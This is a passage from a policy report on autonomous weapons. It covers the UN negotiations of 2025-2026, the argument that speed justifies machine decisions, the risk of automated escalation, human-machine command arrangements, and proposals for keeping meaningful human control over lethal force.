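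Support for negotiating a treaty grew while the group worked on the text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states issued a joint statement in September 2025 saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will and campaigns for a treaty.

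The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted at the last minute on deleting important paragraphs. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said at the adoption that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. If other states read the text the same way, it would allow a person to exercise control entirely before launch.

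In October the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on additional rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Support for adopting binding rules soon was narrower, at about 100 states.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early the next morning. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, says Russia also dragged out the talks.

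The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both reactions are fair. The group previously had to formulate elements of a possible instrument and now has a mandate to develop the instrument itself, but any state can still block a binding result in 2028.

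States that want a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating one elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and Israel could refuse to join, as they did with that ban. Such a treaty might still influence these three if their allies and suppliers joined, but it wouldn't directly limit the weapons of the states that voted against negotiating.

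## Does the need for speed justify leaving the decision to a machine?

The law of war allows machines to carry out some attacks without a person approving each one, but armed forces still have to decide when to let them. The usual argument for doing so is speed:

1. Some attacks leave less time than a person needs to decide.
2. If nobody responds in time, people die.
3. No other measure would protect them as well.
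4. The machine is accurate enough.
5. So the machine may decide.

### When a missile is coming

All four premises can be true for a supersonic missile that comes over the horizon. The crew in the earlier example had about 9 seconds to decide, and less than that for each missile if several arrived together. If the ship doesn't respond, the missile will probably hit it.

The third premise, that nothing else would work as well, is more doubtful before the battle than during it. A navy can put a radar on an aircraft or keep the ship further from a hostile coast, and either might give the crew minutes to respond. Once the missile has come over the horizon, it is too late for these measures, so the ship's captain can truthfully claim that nothing else would work as well, even if the admiral who planned the voyage can't.

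The fourth premise depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that holding fire costs L lives if the alarm is real, and that firing costs M lives if it is false. If every shot hits and every life counts the same, firing loses fewer lives on average as long as the probability of a false alarm is below

L / (L + M)

If the missile would kill 30 sailors and the object could otherwise only be a friendly jet with two people aboard, the ship should fire even if the alarm is probably false, as long as the chance of a false alarm is below 30/32, or 94%. If the object could instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, that limit falls to about 9%. So the same gun can identify targets accurately enough for use over an empty sea but not near an airport. Comparing expected deaths in this way isn't a legal test, because the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets.

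### When the machine is attacking

Now suppose an uncrewed jet finds what may be a missile launcher parked in a valley, and nobody has fired yet.

Even when an attack is urgent, a person may have time to approve it. A mobile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, but a person who has been watching it needs only seconds to approve an attack. A 2026 paper by ARI, a US advocacy group that works on AI policy, quotes Paul Scharre, who co-edited the NATO volume on autonomy. He argues that homing weapons already steer themselves, so the person only has to authorise the target, which for many uses causes little delay.

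The pilot may be unable to approve the attack because the jet has lost its radio link. ARI considers this the strongest practical case for taking people out of the loop, but warns that mistakes are also most dangerous here because nobody can stop them. This argument is different from the one about speed, because even an extra hour would not help a pilot who couldn't reach the jet.

Holding fire also risks less. If the launcher threatens only the jet, the team may lose the jet, but nobody is aboard. If it threatens a city, people could die because the team waited, though this is less certain than with a missile already in flight. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the launcher will fire before anyone can attack it again, and that its missile would kill 20 people. Holding fire would then lead to two deaths on average. If the object might instead be a bus carrying 10 people, the formula's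 limit is 2/12, or 17%.

The team has alternatives too. It could send another aircraft to look, pass a request for approval through a relay, or follow the launcher until it reaches open ground.

Finally, a launcher is harder to recognise than a missile. An anti-ship missile must fly fast towards the ship, while a crew can cover a launcher with a tarpaulin and park it among trucks. Software that learns from examples may recognise launchers in one country and fail in another. ARI describes how Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, at first had suitable training images only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. The programme proved of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded, and satellite images of Ukraine had to be added to its training data. Enemies can also cause such failures deliberately. In one demonstration, a few pieces of tape on a stop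 sign led software to classify it as a speed limit sign.

The need for speed can therefore justify letting a machine shoot down missiles in an area the crew has checked. It seldom justifies letting a machine choose whom to attack, because the attacker usually has more time, more alternatives and less to lose by waiting.

### If the enemy's machines are faster

A more general version of the argument is that if the enemy's machines act faster than our people can, the enemy will win unless we also let machines decide. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that systems that rely less on human decisions will begin to dominate. People would then improve the software between battles but no longer direct it during them.

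Simonetti and Tripodi quote a similar prediction from James Cartwright, a US Marine general, who said in 2007 that "the decision cycle of the future is going to be microseconds." They also cite Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who wrote that a side that uses force without restraint compels the other to do the same. In their view, a country that restrains its autonomous weapons gives its rivals a strategic advantage.

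This version of the argument is hard to dismiss because it only requires the machine to beat a slower opponent, not to have good judgment. A government could sincerely want people to make every decision and still conclude that it would be too dangerous to be the only government requiring this.

But removing the person from the decision is only one way to become faster, and often not the best one. In the earlier example, the second Ghost Bat could have moved into position while the crew was still identifying its target, and so fired before the enemy without hurrying anyone. Simonetti and Tripodi themselves expect machines to speed up observation, analysis and action, but want a person to keep control of the decision.

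Acting faster can also mean making mistakes faster. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and 5% of them are wrong. It makes three mistakes an hour, and an officer has a minute to check each proposal. At 600 targets an hour, equally accurate software makes 30 mistakes, and the officer has 6 seconds to check each proposal. ARI reports that AI helped US forces find targets faster in the 2026 war with Iran, and that the same operations produced documented targeting errors. This doesn't prove that speed caused the errors, because slow campaigns have them too.

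The attacker can also often choose the pace. A commander deciding when to attack a launcher doesn't have to act in microseconds just because the enemy's air defences do, but the crew defending against her missiles has to keep up with them. The competitive argument therefore justifies fast defences much better than autonomous attacks. The case for autonomous attacks is somewhat stronger in a long battle, where each side is attacking and defending at the same time and a launcher that survives can fire again.

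An enemy can also exploit a fast, predictable system. If the system fires at everything that looks like a missile, cheap decoys can empty its magazine before the real attack.

The evidence that machines will dominate is also weaker than confident predictions suggest. The 2019 paper compares an autonomous group of Aegis ships to StarCraft, a computer strategy game, but says the two differ in scale and consequences. The software also has less to work out in StarCraft, where it knows which units belong to the enemy and no airliners fly through the battle. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, complains that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate. One of his examples is Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

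### How two automated forces could start a war

If both sides use fast machines, a conflict may escalate before their leaders understand what is happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this fear of "flash wars".

The danger comes mainly from systems that attack the launcher as well as the incoming missile, because they threaten the other side's forces and give its machines a new attack to respond to. An interceptor that only destroys the missile doesn't do this. If two armies near a disputed border both used systems that attack launchers, and each responded to an attack within 5 seconds by launching one of its own, a single shot at a false radar track could lead to 12 further attacks within a minute, probably before either government had heard about the first. If each side launched twice as many weapons as it had just faced, the salvo fired after 30 seconds would contain 64 weapons.

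Researchers have explored such risks in wargames, in which people play the leaders or commanders in a fictional conflict. In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which reports on a game involving AI and autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by changing how autonomously their forces operated. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

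A leader who switches her forces to a more autonomous setting may look determined, but she makes it harder to stop those forces if the other side starts to back down. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that someone wants to de-escalate. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that an enemy who attacks a crewed ship risks killing its crew and provoking a stronger response.

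RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends running games with other scenarios. One game can show a way that escalation could happen, but not how often it would. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders, and the machines in a wargame behave only as its designers imagine they would.

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Its battles involved companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers, so they are more useful for studying tactics than how wars start. The researchers also wrote the vehicles' abilities into the rules, so a victory for the autonomous vehicles would be poor evidence that they would win a real battle.

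*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often agreed with the experts but also differed from them in significant ways. These differences are a reason to be cautious about using such models to advise leaders, although newer models may behave differently. The study provides little evidence about weapons that return fire within seconds.

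Another study, which RAND conducted for the US Air Force, concluded that a single technology usually contributes to a failure of deterrence without being its main cause. The risk is greatest when several technologies combine to worsen older problems, such as fear of a surprise attack. Autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cause a war between governments that were otherwise at ease, but they could leave frightened governments with less time to correct a mistake.

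Armed forces could keep much of the benefit of speed while reducing this danger. They could let machines shoot down incoming weapons but require a person to approve any attack on whatever launched them. This would sometimes let a launcher fire again, but that risk is probably worth accepting before a war has begun.

### Who leads the team?

Even if a person approves each attack, the machine may be leading in practice. Scharre prefers a human-machine team he calls a "centaur", after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. People direct the machines and supply judgment, while the machines supply speed, sensors and precision. His examples include the US Army's gun for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds, which needs an operator to authorise each engagement so that it doesn't hit friendly aircraft.

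Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the opposite arrangement to be more common, with software giving instructions and people carrying them out. They call this a minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body. They argue that AI is improving faster than robotics, so machines will replace people in choosing targets sooner than in carrying shells through mud. Amazon's warehouses already work in a similar way, with software telling workers which goods to collect and where to find them.

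Their argument is most convincing on land. Soldiers still have to tow guns into position, load them and clear buildings, while software can combine reports from drones and satellites to choose what the guns should hit. Soldiers could also wear headsets that mark threats. They may gradually come to treat such advice as an order, because a soldier who ignores software with information about much more of the battlefield may endanger the rest of the squad.

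At sea, people would load weapons and repair engines while software planned routes and ranked targets. The argument for this division of labor is weaker in the air, since an uncrewed jet needs no manual work once it has taken off. The air force would have little reason to include a pilot in the team if software could also supply all the judgment, and pilots are included largely because people still doubt that it can.

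Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some apparent centaurs, including the Army's gun, are already minotaurs. If the gun's operator almost never rejects its recommendations, her approval may add little, or the recommendations may be good. A better test would be to insert false alarms into exercises and count how many she stops.

Scharre's supporters can reply that automation bias is a reason to improve training and displays, and does not make the machine a suitable leader. Software is also bad at handling the unexpected situations and moral choices that a leader faces. Sparrow and Henschke answer that context can make some of these choices easier. For example, every enemy tank in a certain area may be a lawful target. That is true in some battles, but even then a crew may be trying to surrender.

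They also claim that minotaurs would reduce friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. If true, this would be a powerful moral argument, but they offer no combat data to support it. The Patriot losses show that a machine's advice can also cause friendly fire.

Some people object to machine leadership even if it works, because a machine can't respect soldiers as people with purposes of their own or give them reasons they could accept. Sparrow and Henschke take this seriously but note that human officers also send soldiers to their deaths, sometimes without explanation. It may matter how demanding the machine's orders are and how long people must follow them.

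Airline pilots already follow their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb, even if a human controller tells them to descend. That instruction lasts seconds and protects everyone aboard. Obeying it doesn't commit anyone to obeying a machine's order to attack a village.

The dispute also depends on whom we count as part of the team. Sparrow and Henschke accept that a squad led by software could answer to a human officer, which would make the larger unit a centaur. They expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible. That person would still have command, as this report uses the term, but might have little control over what the squad did in the next minute.

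### Do five seconds buy judgment?

ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

According to ARI, people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, and extra time helps less after that. ARI cites a laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), who showed people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People's memory of where the cars were stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An operator judging an aircraft needs to know how it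 is moving as well as where it is, so the study arguably supports a longer window, although its participants did not have to decide whether to kill anyone.

ARI's proposal of 5 seconds is hard to reconcile with its own account of the Patriot losses. In that account, ARI argues that an operator can't properly assess and override the computer when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, so manual and automatic modes become much the same. If so, 5 seconds is too short. ARI calls 5 seconds a bare minimum and accepts that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

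Five seconds gives an operator a chance to use a judgment she has already formed, but seldom enough time to form a new one. If she has watched the launcher for ten minutes, she can check that no bus has stopped beside it and then approve the attack. But if an unfamiliar icon has just appeared while she was directing another jet, she can do little except trust it or reject it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) observes that an operator who presses a button by reflex is exercising "little, if any, judgment".

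The exemption makes sense, but it means the rule would mostly apply where 5 seconds is easy to spare. A truck driving at 10 metres per second moves only 50 metres in that time. Congress could set a much longer minimum for planned attacks on the ground, perhaps 30 seconds or a minute, without losing many targets. A short minimum might do harm if designers treated it as the normal time to allow.

A law would also have to settle what happens if the operator doesn't respond. If the weapon then fires, she is only on the loop, and someone could die because she was distracted. If it holds fire, she is in the loop, and the length of the window matters less because the weapon won't fire until she approves. The law would need to specify whether each target gets its own window. At 5 seconds each, twenty targets would take 100 seconds, but an operator with 5 seconds for the whole group would have a quarter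 of a second per target.

The proposal's main benefit may be that it would make human approval the rule and require a commander to justify each exception, which has little to do with the number of seconds allowed. For example, a jet that has lost its link would need an exception because nobody could reach it during the window.

### Can a machine carry out a person's will?

Wood (2026), a philosopher, also challenges the assumption that a person must decide at the last moment. He argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it. His simplest example is a thermostat. If he sets it to 72°F, it adjusts the heating without further input, but the temperature is still the result of his choice. He calls such a machine "will-extending" because it carries out what its user wants.

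Wood applies this to an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. The user could also require several sensors to agree before it attacked. These limits narrow what the weapon can do until its attacks closely match the user's intentions. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

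A warship's gun fits this description. It can fire in a split second and still leave the decision to the crew, which weakens the conclusion of the speed argument.

The thermostat comparison is less convincing for a weapon that searches for an hour. Wood replies that people control their actions but never fully control the outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade, even though a civilian may be inside. But the grenade explodes within seconds, while the drone in the earlier example found its target truck half an hour after launch, with families beside it. The drone would carry out the commander's order, but she might no longer want the attack if she could see the road.

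Limits on the target, area and time can reduce this gap, and they have to fit together. If farmers stay away from the anti-tank weapon at night, the permission to attack should expire before dawn. Permission to attack a moving launcher might have to expire within a minute, as the earlier calculation suggested, so the weapon will sometimes miss a real target. Missing a target is easier to accept in an attack than in missile defence, where an expired permission could leave a ship undefended.

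The user also needs to know under what conditions the weapon fails. Wood makes competence a condition of control. He excludes weapons that keep learning after launch because their behaviour could change in ways the user didn't foresee. ARI would require makers to document each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract.

Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he doesn't claim that every weapon under human control is acceptable. A commander who sends such a weapon into a crowded market may have full control of it and still commit a crime. Wood answers the objection that nobody is in control, but each attack still needs its own justification.

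Wood is more worried about some systems that leave the final choice to a person. An officer who receives a list of targets from software may approve them because the software has processed more information than she has. Wood calls this "will-offloading" and says that such people have become minotaurs. By his standard, a commander who spends an hour setting limits for a drone she can't recall may exercise more control than an officer who approves a new target every 5 seconds. But if planning software proposes the area, time limit and target description, and the commander accepts them all after a glance, she too has handed over most of the decision, before the drone even takes off.
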